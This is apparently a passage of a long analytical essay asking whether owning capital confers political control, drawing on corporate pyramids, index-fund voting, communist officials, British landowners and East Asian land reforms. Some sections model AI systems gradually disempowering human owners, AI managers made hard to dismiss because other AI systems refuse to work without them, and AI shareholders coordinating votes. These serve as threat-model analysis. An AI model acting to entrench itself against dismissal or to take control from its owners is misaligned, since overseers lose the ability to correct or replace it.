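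Pyramids could give AI systems control of an economy's capital well before they owned 90 per cent of it. In the earlier growth example, AI systems held 13 per cent of a country's capital after 20 years and 89 per cent after 50. If they arranged the 13 per cent in three-layer pyramids, they could in principle control nearly all of the country's capital 30 years earlier. But other investors would have to supply the remaining 87 per cent and accept having no say. The pyramids would also depend on company law, which governments can change, and some governments have already dismantled pyramids this way.

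### Inferring control from shareholdings

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) is the best-known attempt to measure corporate control worldwide. It traced the shareholdings of 43,060 multinational companies through a 2007 database, which produced a network of about 600,000 firms and people joined by a million ownership ties. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston calculated that 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the multinationals' revenue. They also calculated that a core of 147 companies, three quarters of them financial, held nearly 40 per cent of the control over that revenue and had almost full control over itself.

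These figures depend on the rule used to turn shares into control. Suppose an investment fund owns 6 per cent of a company and 94 other people own 1 per cent each. The main rule that Vitali and colleagues used gives control only to a shareholder with more than half the shares, so the fund has none. A second rule treats control as equal to ownership, so the fund has 6 per cent. A third squares each holding and divides it by the sum of the squares, which gives the fund 36/(36 + 94), or about 28 per cent.

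The concentration was similar under all three rules, but every rule starts from shareholdings and none uses evidence of who made a decision. *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016), a later study of more than 40,000 listed companies, used a better measure of voting power, the Shapley-Shubik index. It counts how often a shareholder's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two of them make a majority, so each has a third of the power. But like the three rules, the index measures what shareholders could do with their votes, which they may not use.

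In their network study, Vitali and colleagues claimed only that the core's members were in a position to exert considerable control, and wrote that nobody had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. Newspapers took the study to mean that 147 financial groups ran the world. *Global Corporate Control* (2014) objects that institutional investors don't have the same interests in every situation, and don't always have the will or energy to influence managers. Some large shareholders do use their position. For example, *The architecture of power* (2019) mentions BlackRock's demand that ExxonMobil assess its exposure to climate policy.

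Companies in the core also owned about three quarters of one another's shares. When companies own each other in a circle, the managers who vote those shares answer largely to other managers, so such a network could concentrate control without giving it to any capitalist. Belonging to the core also did not put a company above the state. Lehman Brothers was among the 50 most powerful shareholders in the 2007 data, and it went bankrupt in 2008 when the American government declined to rescue it.

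### Officials who run public property

Citizens who own a national railway have even less control over it than the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had over their company. They can't sell their stake, and the vote they cast every few years covers the railway, the schools and every other issue at once. Ministers appoint the managers, whom most citizens could not name.

Milovan Djilas made the strongest version of this argument about communist states. He had been a close colleague of the Yugoslav leader Tito until the party removed him from its leadership in 1954, and he was in prison when an American publisher released *The New Class* in 1957. By law, Yugoslav factories belonged to society, and elected workers' councils managed them. But Djilas argued that party officials in Yugoslavia and the Soviet bloc decided how to use nationalised property and took the best of what it produced, including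 villas and cars. In Roman law, to own something is to use it, enjoy it and dispose of it. Officials collectively did all three, so Djilas called them a new owning class.

Leon Trotsky had already rejected that label in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936). He pointed out that Soviet officials had no shares to sell or leave to their children, and that an official who lost his post lost his privileges with it. He expected them to try to turn their positions into property. When communist rule collapsed, many managers and officials did acquire the enterprises they had been running, which suggests that legal ownership was worth having even for people who already had control.

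Djilas was a disillusioned insider writing a polemic, and he probably made the officials sound more united than they were. His account of how they gained control is harder to dispute. The party first won power, by force of arms in Russia and Yugoslavia, and then took the factories. It came to rule without first owning anything, which counts against the idea that rule usually comes from ownership. This history also suggests that putting AI capital in public ownership might not protect people, because whoever ran the state would decide what the machines did, even though citizens held the title.

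### AI managers and human owners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that people could not rely on their property to keep control of an AI economy. Even now, investors can do little more than stop the worst abuses, because managers know the business and give it their full attention. AI managers would also think faster, coordinate better and work in new industries that their human owners barely understood. People might therefore lose practical control long before they stopped owning the companies.

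Millidge thinks people would gradually lose their shares too. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and investors who buy shares in every established company miss much of the growth in young ones. Owners would also struggle to charge AI systems the full value of using their capital, because they wouldn't know how much the systems could earn with it. The systems could keep the difference and reinvest it. If people lost 1 per cent of their share to AI systems in each round of growth, they would have half left after 69 rounds.

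That calculation assumes that AI systems never lose any of their share to people. If they also lost 4 per cent of it to people in each round, through bad investments or taxes, the human share would settle at 80 per cent. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, because states have been growing stronger and paying out more in welfare. He also thinks people could be much richer than they are now while owning a shrinking part of the economy.

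One reader replied that the argument fails if developers learn to make AI systems that reliably serve their owners and are as capable as any others. Human owners would then know as much as their rivals and have managers who shared their goals, like eighteenth-century aristocrats entering the industrial revolution with their own devoted industrialists and engineers. This reply works only if owners can tell whether their systems are loyal, since otherwise they are in the same position as the Pennsylvania's shareholders.

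Other readers shared Thompson's doubt that property law would survive very powerful AI systems. One reply was that governments may build the most dangerous systems for their armies and police, whose job is to defend the existing order. Readers also questioned Millidge's remedy of preventing AI systems from pursuing long-term goals independently of people. He sees little commercial reason to build systems that do. A critic replied that an employee who can carry out a project over several years is worth more than one who can't, so companies would want AI systems that could do the same.

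Human owners would still have the legal right to dismiss an AI manager, but doing so might damage the company too much. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. The board clearly had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it had no one else to do the employees' work. An AI manager would be just as hard to dismiss if the company's other AI systems refused to work without it, or if nobody else understood how the company ran. An owner who could switch to a rival developer's system overnight would be much safer. Selling the shares would not help, because the buyer would get the same manager.

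### AI owners and human managers

AI systems that owned property, through companies or under some future law, could also lack control of it. Means used the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian makes the decisions. An AI owner could be more dependent than the child. It would run on servers that someone else could switch off, and a developer with access to its software could retrain it to vote its shares differently. The developer would then control everything the system owned, even if the shares were still registered to the system.

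An AI owner that escaped such dependence would have an advantage over human shareholders. Managers of companies with thousands of small shareholders are secure mainly because organising those shareholders costs more than any one of them stands to gain. A thousand AI systems that each owned 0.1 per cent of a company could read all its accounts, agree on a new board and vote together at almost no cost.

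## Large index funds as concentrated shareholders

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the American fund managers often called the Big Three, hold about a fifth of the US stock market, mostly for other people. They have gathered millions of small stakes into large blocks of votes, which the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders could not do for themselves. If holding many shares were enough to give an investor power over a government, these firms should have some.

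### How three firms came to hold so many votes

An index fund buys the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's market value. It doesn't need experts to choose shares, so it is cheap to run. A saver with $10,000 in one of the largest funds pays about $3 a year. Funds that pay experts to choose shares charge much more, and most do worse than the index after fees. According to Bebchuk and Hirst's *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the proportion of equity mutual fund money held in index funds rose from 4 per cent in 1995 to 34 per cent in 2015.

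Between 2009 and 2018, the Big Three took in 82 per cent of the net inflow to American investment funds. Bebchuk and Hirst explain that a fund with a hundred times its rival's assets costs much less than a hundred times as much to run, so it can charge lower fees. Investors can also trade in and out of a large fund more cheaply. A small competitor gains little from a new product because the Big Three can quickly copy it.

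Savers in an index fund receive the gains and losses, but the manager casts the votes. If the market rises by 10 per cent, a saver with $10,000 in a fund of 500 companies gains $1,000, while the manager's annual fee rises from $3.00 to $3.30. She has no say in electing the companies' directors unless the manager offers her one. The manager can't sell the fund's shares in a company it dislikes, because the fund has to hold whatever is in the index.

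### Shares and votes

In 1998 the three firms together held an average of 5.2 per cent of each S&P 500 company. By 2017 they held 20.5 per cent, and they cast 25.4 per cent of the votes because many other shareholders didn't vote. In 2015 their combined stake was the largest in 1,662 of about 3,900 listed American companies, and in 438 of the S&P 500. Many of the big exceptions, such as Amazon, Facebook and Walmart, had a founder or a family as the main shareholder. The combined figures make the firms look more united than they are, since they compete for the same savers.

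Bebchuk and Hirst projected these figures forward by assuming that everyone else's holdings would keep shrinking by 0.84 per cent a year. The Big Three would then own 27.6 per cent of the average S&P 500 company in 2028. If 73 per cent of the other shares voted, as they did on average between 2008 and 2017, the Big Three's share of the votes would be

27.6 / (27.6 + 0.73 × 72.4) ≈ 34 per cent.

By 2038 it would be about 41 per cent.

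It is hard to tell whether the projection is on track. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts their holdings at roughly 20 per cent of the American stock market. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) gives 15 to 16 per cent of the S&P 500, though it also describes the three as the top shareholders in over 75 per cent of those companies. An average across companies counts a small company as heavily as Apple, so it can differ considerably from a share of total market value. By either estimate, the firms own far less than 90 per cent of the country's capital, much of which is not in listed companies.

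### How they vote

The Big Three nearly always side with management. In the 2025 voting year, they backed 98.7 per cent of management's resolutions at large and medium-sized American companies and 7.5 per cent of shareholder proposals, according to Stewart (2026) in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*. Forty smaller American fund managers supported 28.8 per cent of the shareholder proposals on average. Vanguard voted for 8.6 per cent of activist investors' board candidates in 2025, State Street for 11 per cent and BlackRock for 14 per cent, Goswami reports.

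These rates somewhat overstate how passive the firms are. About 78 per cent of management's resolutions are director elections, and most of those have no rival candidate. A board that expects BlackRock to oppose a pay package may also trim it before the vote, and BlackRock's vote for the trimmed package then counts as support for management. If the firms have influence, much of it would come through private meetings.

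The largest index fund managers can decide a close contest. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four directors, arguing that the company had invested badly and had no serious plan for a world that burned less oil. BlackRock voted for three of the nominees, Vanguard and State Street voted for two each, and three won seats. Engine No. 1 would almost certainly have lost without the index managers' votes. But the managers hadn't started the campaign, and the new directors held only three of the board's twelve seats. Exxon stayed in the oil business and later bought the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The same three managers had backed the chief executive of the chemical company DuPont against the activist Nelson Peltz in 2015, and Peltz lost.

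### Why index managers seldom intervene

Bebchuk and Hirst think index managers defer to company executives because they gain little from challenging them. Suppose a manager's funds hold $1 billion of shares in a badly run company, and pressing for better directors would raise their value by 1 per cent, or $10 million. With a fee of 0.05 per cent, the manager would earn an extra $5,000 a year, and its savers would get the rest. A hedge fund that kept a fifth of its investors' profits would earn $2 million from the same improvement. The index manager wouldn't attract new customers either, because rival funds tracking the same index would rise by the same amount without paying for the campaign.

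Index fund managers also have reasons to avoid confronting the companies whose shares they hold. They sell retirement plans to these companies, and an executive they have embarrassed might take that business elsewhere. If they intervened often, politicians might decide they had too much power and restrict them.

Their spending fits this account. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock spent less than four days of staff time and $5,000 a year overseeing each billion-dollar holding, and that Vanguard and State Street each spent less than two days and $2,500, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. In a companion study, they counted 45 people doing this work at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street. Each firm had more than 11,000 companies in its portfolio.

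Index fund managers have some incentive to improve bad companies because they can't sell them, and they can use one policy on executive pay to guide votes at thousands of companies. The law professor John Coates worries that about a dozen management teams at investment firms will gain practical power over most American public companies and use it too much. Bebchuk and Hirst are more concerned that the Big Three will use their power too little, leaving executives without a check. The voting figures for 2025 support Bebchuk and Hirst's view. Ownership has become much more concentrated since Berle and Means wrote, but executives still run most companies with little interference from shareholders.

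### Common ownership and airline fares

Large shareholders might affect companies without giving orders. Suppose a fare cut would bring one airline $10 million in extra profit and cost its rival $15 million. Someone who owns shares only in the first airline would want the cut, but a fund with 7 per cent of both would lose $350,000. Common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms, could therefore raise fares if airlines act in their shareholders' interests.

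José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this in "Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" (2018), using US airline fares from 2001 to 2014. The usual index of market concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a route split equally between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000. Azar and his colleagues used a version that adjusts for shared owners. If the same investors held both airlines in the same proportions, the route would score 10,000, the same as a monopoly. They compared each route with itself over time and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route.

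Fares and ownership might have moved together for some other reason, so they also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline shares. BlackRock presumably didn't make the purchase because of fares on particular routes. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

"Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry" (2022), by Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, disputed the result. The adjusted index combines investors' stakes with the airlines' market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. They found that the correlation came from the market shares rather than the stakes. The results also depended on assumptions about how much control shareholders kept in the several airlines that went bankrupt during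 the period. Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021) looked across many industries and found no robust link between common ownership and higher profits or prices.

Critics also ask how a firm that spends two days a year on an airline could influence its fares. Defenders answer that the firm wouldn't need to intervene, because executives may compete less hard if their shareholders never push them to take customers from rivals. That is plausible, but the evidence for an effect on fares is now too disputed to rely on heavily. Even if the effect is real, it gives investors some power over fares, but not over the police or the law.

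### How officials pushed back

American officials have restricted how the Big Three use their votes without taking away any of their shares. An investor that owns more than 5 per cent of a company has to report the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Passive investors can use a short form, Schedule 13G, if they certify that they don't hold the shares to change or influence control of the company. Losing the short form would mean an enormous amount of paperwork for a firm with stakes of that size in thousands of companies.

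SEC staff used to assure investors that they could discuss pay or environmental policy with executives and keep the short form, as the law firm Skadden (2025) explains. They withdrew that assurance on 11 February 2025. An investor could still express its views but might lose the short form if it pressed for specific changes, for instance by making its votes for directors depend on them. BlackRock and Vanguard suspended their meetings with companies. BlackRock resumed on 24 February and Vanguard in early March, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025). BlackRock held 2,584 meetings in the year to June 2025, 28 per cent fewer than the year before, and an adviser on shareholder votes told the press that the guidance was "100% the cause" (The Star's *BlackRock, Vanguard trim company meetings under new SEC rules*, 2025).

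The SEC staff softened this slightly in September 2026 but kept the ban on pressure. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026) explains that an investor will not lose the right to use the short form just by attending a meeting the company asked for or explaining a past vote. Two weeks later, the SEC proposed to stop overseeing shareholder proposals altogether and leave them to the states, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*.

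Texas and other Republican-led states sued the Big Three in 2024, using an argument close to the theory of common ownership. They claimed that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output, raising electricity prices. The firms denied it. Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $29.5 million and promised not to direct companies' strategies, threaten to sell their shares, or nominate directors, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit. In November a federal judge narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims on behalf of their electricity consumers, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*.

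Another remedy is pass-through voting, which gives savers a say in how funds vote the shares bought with their money. The settlement requires Vanguard to offer it in funds that hold at least half of its American equity fund assets. Bloomberg (2025) noted that BlackRock and State Street had similar programmes. Pass-through voting may change less than its supporters hope, since about 71 per cent of individual shareholders don't vote the shares they own directly.

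In December 2026 the SEC went further and told fund managers that they could agree with clients not to vote, or to copy how other shareholders voted (SEC, 2026). Either choice would give the remaining voters more influence. Suppose the Big Three hold 20 per cent of a company, its founder holds 15 per cent, and the holders of 73 per cent of the other shares vote. The founder casts 18 per cent of the votes if the Big Three vote and 24 per cent if they don't.

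### Large holdings without rule

In February 2025, two of the Big Three, which together manage about $22 trillion, stopped meeting companies for weeks. Congress had passed no new law, and guidance from the SEC's staff was enough to make them stop. The Big Three did not choose the government that restricted them, and they could not stop it. This is strong evidence that owning enough shares does not automatically give the owner control of society.

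The example of the index funds is much weaker evidence about an owner who wants to rule. The Big Three hold savers' money, under licence from the regulator that restricted them, and have not tried to take over the state. Their clients can also withdraw their money. In 2024 a Texas fund that pays for public schools took $8.5 billion out of BlackRock over its approach to oil and gas. That was less than a thousandth of the money BlackRock managed, but a fight with every such client would have cost it far more.

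According to *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026), BlackRock has since regained the favour of the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. If the investment helped win over those leaders, BlackRock gained more influence in Texas by deciding where to build than by voting at shareholder meetings.

AI systems that owned shares for themselves would have much more reason to use their votes than an index manager does. In the earlier example, the manager earned $5,000 a year from an improvement worth $10 million, while an owner would keep the whole $10 million. No saver could withdraw money if she disliked how the AI systems voted.

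## Landed aristocracies and the land reforms that ended their rule

The great landowners of Victorian Britain are probably the best-documented case of people who both owned much of a country's capital and governed the country. Unlike index fund managers, they kept the income from their property, and many of them also sat in Parliament, tried poachers and commanded soldiers. They stopped governing while they still owned most of the land. Landlords in East Asia lost the land itself within a few years, to governments backed by armies.

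### What British landowners held

In 1872 the House of Lords debated radical claims that a handful of people owned Britain. Christophers recalls in *England's new enclosures* that Charles Wood, a former finance minister, objected to newspaper statements about the "wonderfully small number" of landed proprietors. The government then surveyed landownership, which showed that the radicals were right. According to the historian Evans, 7,000 people owned over 80 per cent of the United Kingdom by 1873, when its population was 32 million. In England, 363 people owned more than 10,000 acres each.

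Ownership could be even more concentrated locally. *The Case for Land Nationalisation*, by the campaigner Hyder, cites figures for North Dorset, where almost all the land in 60 of the 92 parishes belonged to one owner or two neighbouring ones. A labourer there who quarrelled with his landlord might have to leave the parish to find another cottage.

By Piketty's estimates, farmland made up more than half of Britain's capital around 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910, as railways, factories, houses and foreign investments grew. The great landowners governed the country although, even at their height, they held far less than 90 per cent of its capital.

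### Office, courts and the army

Landed aristocracies ruled partly because the law reserved offices for people with land. From 1710 an English county MP needed land that yielded £600 a year. Parliament let other property count from 1838 and dropped the requirement in 1858. Most members of the House of Lords inherited both their seats and their estates. Landed families also supplied a majority of the House of Commons until the 1880s, and most ministers in nearly every cabinet until 1905.

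In the countryside, unpaid magistrates tried minor crimes, set county taxes and oversaw the police. A magistrate normally needed land worth £100 a year, so a man accused of poaching could be tried by the landowner's friends. Elected councils took over most county administration only in 1889.

British army officers bought their commissions until 1871, which kept out most people without private money. The sociologist Peter Razzell estimated that half the officers in 1875 came from aristocratic or gentry families. The soldiers served the Crown, and Parliament had to renew the army's legal authority every year, so no duke could order a regiment to attack the government. But landowners ran Parliament and held many of the officers' posts, so the army was unlikely to turn against them.

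On the four tests, British landowners chose governments, blocked laws, kept their property and had a large part in directing armed force. It is harder to say whether land gave them this power. Some families owed their estates to politics, because they had bought monastic land cheaply after Henry VIII seized it. But bankers and merchants also bought estates and then won seats in Parliament, so land could bring power to people who had none before.

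### How land produced votes

Until 1872, British voters announced their choice in public, and many rented farms that a landlord could take back at short notice. Lord Stanley said in 1841 that people predicted the result of a county election by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each. After the 1868 general election, some landlords in west Wales evicted tenants who had voted Liberal.

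*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, working paper 2006, final version 2008) explains why landlords were so good at controlling their workers' votes. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he pays them a little more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses the ones he catches shirking. Suppose a place on his estate is worth 100 a year to a family that would have only 80 outside it. A party that approached the worker directly would have to pay him enough to vote against the side he prefers. The landlord can get the same vote for less, because he can threaten to dismiss the worker, which would leave the family 20 a year worse off. Parties therefore buy votes from landlords, with money or favourable laws, and land becomes more valuable because owning it brings control of the workers' votes.

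Baland and Robinson tested whether landlords controlled their workers' votes in Chile, where permanent estate workers called *inquilinos* often depended on their landlord for a home as well as a job. Only literate people could register to vote, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, and they went with them to the polls. Each party printed its own ballot, and anyone voting Socialist had to ask for the Socialist one. In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party, so nobody could see whom a worker had chosen.

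Between the 1957 and 1965 elections, the right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by about 30 percentage points in municipalities with many inquilinos and by about 16 in the others. In Colchagua province, their share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 per cent. Before the reform, municipalities with more inquilinos were more likely to vote for the right, but by 1965 they no longer were.

The estimates are less certain than the simple comparison suggests. Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about how many inquilinos had registered, and some of their results weaken when the analysis allows each province its own trend. The Christian Democrats were also growing quickly in the countryside and might have taken votes from the right even under the old system. Still, an inquilino would have taken a risk by asking for a Christian Democratic ballot while his employer watched.

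The secret ballot also seems to have made estates less valuable. In a later study, which Bellemare describes in *Land and Politics*, Baland and Robinson found that it reduced land prices by about 26 per cent where the inquilino system predominated. They attribute the fall to landlords' loss of control over their workers' votes. Buyers may also have worried about what the newly free voters would do, and they had good reason to. A Christian Democratic government passed a strong land reform law in 1967, and Salvador Allende's government used it to break up most of the remaining large estates. After the army overthrew Allende in 1973, it decided how much of the expropriated land to return to its former owners, and gave back roughly a third.

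### The decline of the British landowners

British landowners' incomes began to fall in the late 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. A quarter of wheat, about 220 kilograms, sold for around 55 shillings in the early 1870s and less than 23 in 1894. Rents fell by about 25 percent across England and by much more in the wheat-growing east.

Meanwhile, landowners were losing control of elections. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and in 1884 extended the vote to most male heads of household in the countryside, including farm labourers. The electorate grew from about 3 million to well over 5 million. Landowners still dominated the Parliaments that passed these laws. Many supported them because they wanted to beat the other party or feared unrest, and some expected their tenants to go on voting as before. Many tenants did, but after the election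 of 1885 landed families no longer had a majority in the Commons.

In 1894 the Liberals introduced an estate duty that taxed land at its market value when the owner died. The top rate was 8 per cent. If an estate earned 3 per cent of its value a year in rent, an heir could pay the duty with less than three years' rent. By 1919 the top rate was 40 per cent, or more than thirteen years' rent, and heirs to the largest estates often had to sell land.

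The Liberal finance minister David Lloyd George went further in 1909. His budget raised taxes on high incomes and inheritances and proposed to take a fifth of future increases in land values. By convention the House of Lords did not reject budgets, but it rejected this one by 350 votes to 75. The Liberals narrowly held on to office in two elections the following year, with support from Irish and Labour MPs. George V agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the landowners, and the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which allowed them to delay a money bill by only a month and most other bills by about two years. The land taxes brought in so little that Lloyd George's government repealed them in 1920.

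Irish landlords lost their estates through sales to their tenants, which the government financed. From 1879 many tenants refused to pay their rent, and the government had to send police and soldiers to protect evictions. It eventually found it easier to buy the landlords out. Under the most generous of several purchase acts, passed in 1903, the Treasury lent tenants the whole price, to be repaid over more than 68 years, and paid landlords a bonus of 12 per cent, so the landlords received a good price for their land. About 3 per cent of Irish farmers owned their farms in 1870, and nearly two thirds did by 1916.

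David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) treats the loss of wealth, status and power as a single process that began around 1880. Falling rents made landowners poorer and less confident just as other people were gaining the vote. The loss of wealth is hard to separate from the loss of power, but most of the political defeats came before the largest land sales. Landowners lost their majority in the Commons in 1885, their dominance of the cabinet in 1905 and their veto in the House of Lords in 1911. By one disputed estimate, a quarter of England then changed hands between 1918 and 1921. Dukes who owned coal mines or parts of London remained enormously rich, yet they lost the veto along with the other peers. I think political reform did more to end landowners' rule than lost wealth did, although falling rents made them easier to defeat.

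Officers from landed families could still frustrate a government after 1911. In March 1914 nearly 60 cavalry officers stationed in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than march against Ulster Protestants who opposed Irish self-government, and ministers could no longer count on the army there.

Land ownership in England is still highly concentrated. Christophers cites research by the writer Guy Shrubsole, who found that about 25,000 owners hold half the land. These owners include companies and public bodies as well as old families, and few people would say that they govern the country.

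### Three land reforms in East Asia

After the Second World War, governments in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea took most rented farmland from landlords and sold it to the tenants who worked it. The American occupation imposed Japan's reform, along with the break-up of the big business groups and a heavy tax on wealth.

| | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 1946 | 1953 | 1950 |
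| Most a landlord could keep | About 1 hectare of rented land, or none if absent | About 3 hectares of average rice land | 3 hectares, or none if absent |
| Compensation | Prices fixed in 1945 | Bonds and shares in state companies | Bonds payable over five years |
| Farmland under tenancy before | 46 per cent | 41 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Farmland under tenancy after | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | Very little |

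The figures for Japan and Taiwan come from Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, and the starting figure for South Korea comes from Park (2013), *Land Reform in Korea*. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, found that the South Korean reform almost eliminated tenancy, though some continued illegally.

All three governments nominally compensated landlords. In Japan, officials based land prices on the price of rice in the autumn of 1945 and did not raise them during several years of severe inflation. The government price of rice rose from 150 yen a bag to 4,600 by 1949. By 1950 the price of an average rice field was worth around 5 per cent of one year's crop, according to Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*. Landlords sued, arguing that the reform violated their constitutional right to property, and the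 Supreme Court ruled against them.

The South Korean government promised landlords bonds worth one and a half times a year's harvest, but the Korean War began three months after the law took effect. Prices in Seoul rose about 26-fold between 1950 and 1953, and the government paid late and valued the grain below its market price. Park cites an estimate that landlords received about a quarter of what the government had promised. Many fled to Busan and sold their bonds cheaply to pay for food. The reform ruined the landlords but helped to create a new group of owners, who bought these bonds and used them to acquire factories that the Japanese had left behind.

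In Taiwan, landlords received bonds and company shares that were worth less than the government claimed, and few landlords could sell them. Tenants paid roughly a third of the market price for their land. But many of the people who lost land were small owners rather than aristocrats. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, report that nearly 100,000 of the about 143,568 hectares transferred under the 1953 law had belonged to some 87,000 joint owners, little more than a hectare each. Expropriating such small owners takes less power than expropriating 7,000 families who run Parliament.

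### Who could impose them

Japan's government proposed a milder reform in 1945 that would have let resident landlords keep about five hectares. The American occupation rejected it and insisted on a stronger one. Local commissions of five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land then decided which fields to transfer. Landlords could appeal to Japanese politicians, who could not overrule General MacArthur.

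In Taiwan, the reformers were the Chinese Nationalists, who had taken over the island from Japan in 1945 and retreated there in 1949 after losing the civil war. They had crushed a Taiwanese uprising in 1947, killing thousands, and imposed martial law. They had few ties to the island's landlords and wanted support from its farmers. On the mainland, the same party had passed a law in 1930 limiting rents to 37.5 per cent of the main crop, but it depended on landlords in many areas and barely enforced the limit. In 1949 it imposed the same limit in Taiwan, where it could make landlords obey.

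South Korea's landlords resisted more. They had many allies in the interim assembly under American military rule, and some members refused even to discuss a land reform bill, which failed in early 1948. The Americans still sold tenants most of the land they had seized from Japanese owners that spring. North Korea had already given land to its peasants in 1946, and many South Koreans wanted the same. Landlords had also lost public respect by cooperating with Japanese rule. South Korea is a partial exception to the idea that only soldiers or dictators can overrule landlords, because an elected assembly passed the main reform before the Korean War began, although that assembly faced an armed rival across the border that was offering farmers free land.

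The United States also encouraged land reform in the Philippines and South Vietnam, where it was not an occupying power. Chiang and colleagues note that landlords there had close ties to the governing politicians, and the reforms achieved much less.

### Why dictators redistributed more land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, the political scientist Albertus found that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies have. This seems surprising, since poor voters would be expected to demand land. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that governments in Latin America alone expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008.

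In a democracy, landowners can often block a reform in parliament or the courts. A dictator can ignore both, but needs a reason to attack landowners, who may be his supporters. Albertus (2011), in *Political regimes and redistribution*, argues that taking land weakens a rival elite and giving it to the poor wins allies. He expects dictators to redistribute land when rulers and landowners have become separate groups, for instance after a foreign occupation or when they belong to different ethnic groups. Peru's generals, few of whom came from landed families, seized power in 1968 and sent troops to take over the great sugar estates the following year.

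Albertus also found that dictators who expropriated stayed in office longer. That may be partly because only secure dictators dared to try. But some evidence suggests that land reform does win support for the people in power. Chiang and colleagues found that Taiwanese townships where more tenants had received land gave the Nationalists more votes decades later. In Japan, places where more households had received land voted slightly more for the right-wing parties in 1955. A socialist had been prime minister for part of the reform, so gratitude doesn't explain this well. Chiang and colleagues think people who had acquired land wanted stability.

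Albertus finds that democracies also redistribute land if landed elites were already weak when democracy began, for example after a revolution. Britain took away its landowners' power without a dictator or an invading army, but it did so slowly and never confiscated their estates wholesale. The quick, nearly uncompensated expropriations mostly came from governments whose soldiers did not depend on landlords.

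### Farming without landlords

Farm output grew in all three East Asian countries after the reforms, though economists now question how much the reforms contributed. Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40 per cent between 1950 and 1961. Kim and Wang attribute at most a sixth of this increase to the sale of public land. Much of that land had been taken over from Japanese sugar companies, and its sale let farmers plant more rice. They found that breaking up private estates had no effect on yields, perhaps because it left some farms too small. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, thinks Japanese farming grew for other reasons, such as better technical knowledge and the return of supplies that had been scarce during the war. Kitamura, in *Tillers of Prosperity*, credits the reform with encouraging farmers to use machines, which freed their children to move to the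 cities. Kim and Lee found that South Korean rice yields grew by about 5 percentage points more in counties where the share of rented land had been 10 points higher.

Even the least favourable of these studies does not find that farming collapsed without landlords. The tenants already knew how to grow rice and stayed on the same fields, so landlords had very little to withhold. A government that expropriated AI systems would be in a much weaker position if the same systems also ran the farms, and weaker still if its army could not operate without them.

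## Nationalization and public stakes in private companies

Taiwan's tenants could grow rice without their landlords, but governments that took over oilfields and copper mines had a harder task because the foreign owners employed the engineers, arranged the tankers and knew the buyers. Many owners could also count on the support of a powerful home government. Most of the big oil companies eventually lost their fields, but some first inflicted heavy losses on the country that took them.

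### The wave of the 1960s and 1970s

According to Decker and Bucheli, the largest of three waves of expropriation since 1900 came in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments in Latin America and in newly independent African and Asian countries took over the local operations of multinational companies. The standard count is by the American scholar Stephen Kobrin, who counted "acts" instead of firms because a giant copper company and a tea estate are hardly comparable. He defined an act as the forced sale or seizure of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. By this measure, developing countries carried out about 560 acts between 1960 and 1979, with a peak of 83 in 1975. The total value of the property is unknown, and *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, states that complete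 figures were virtually impossible to obtain even for American firms.

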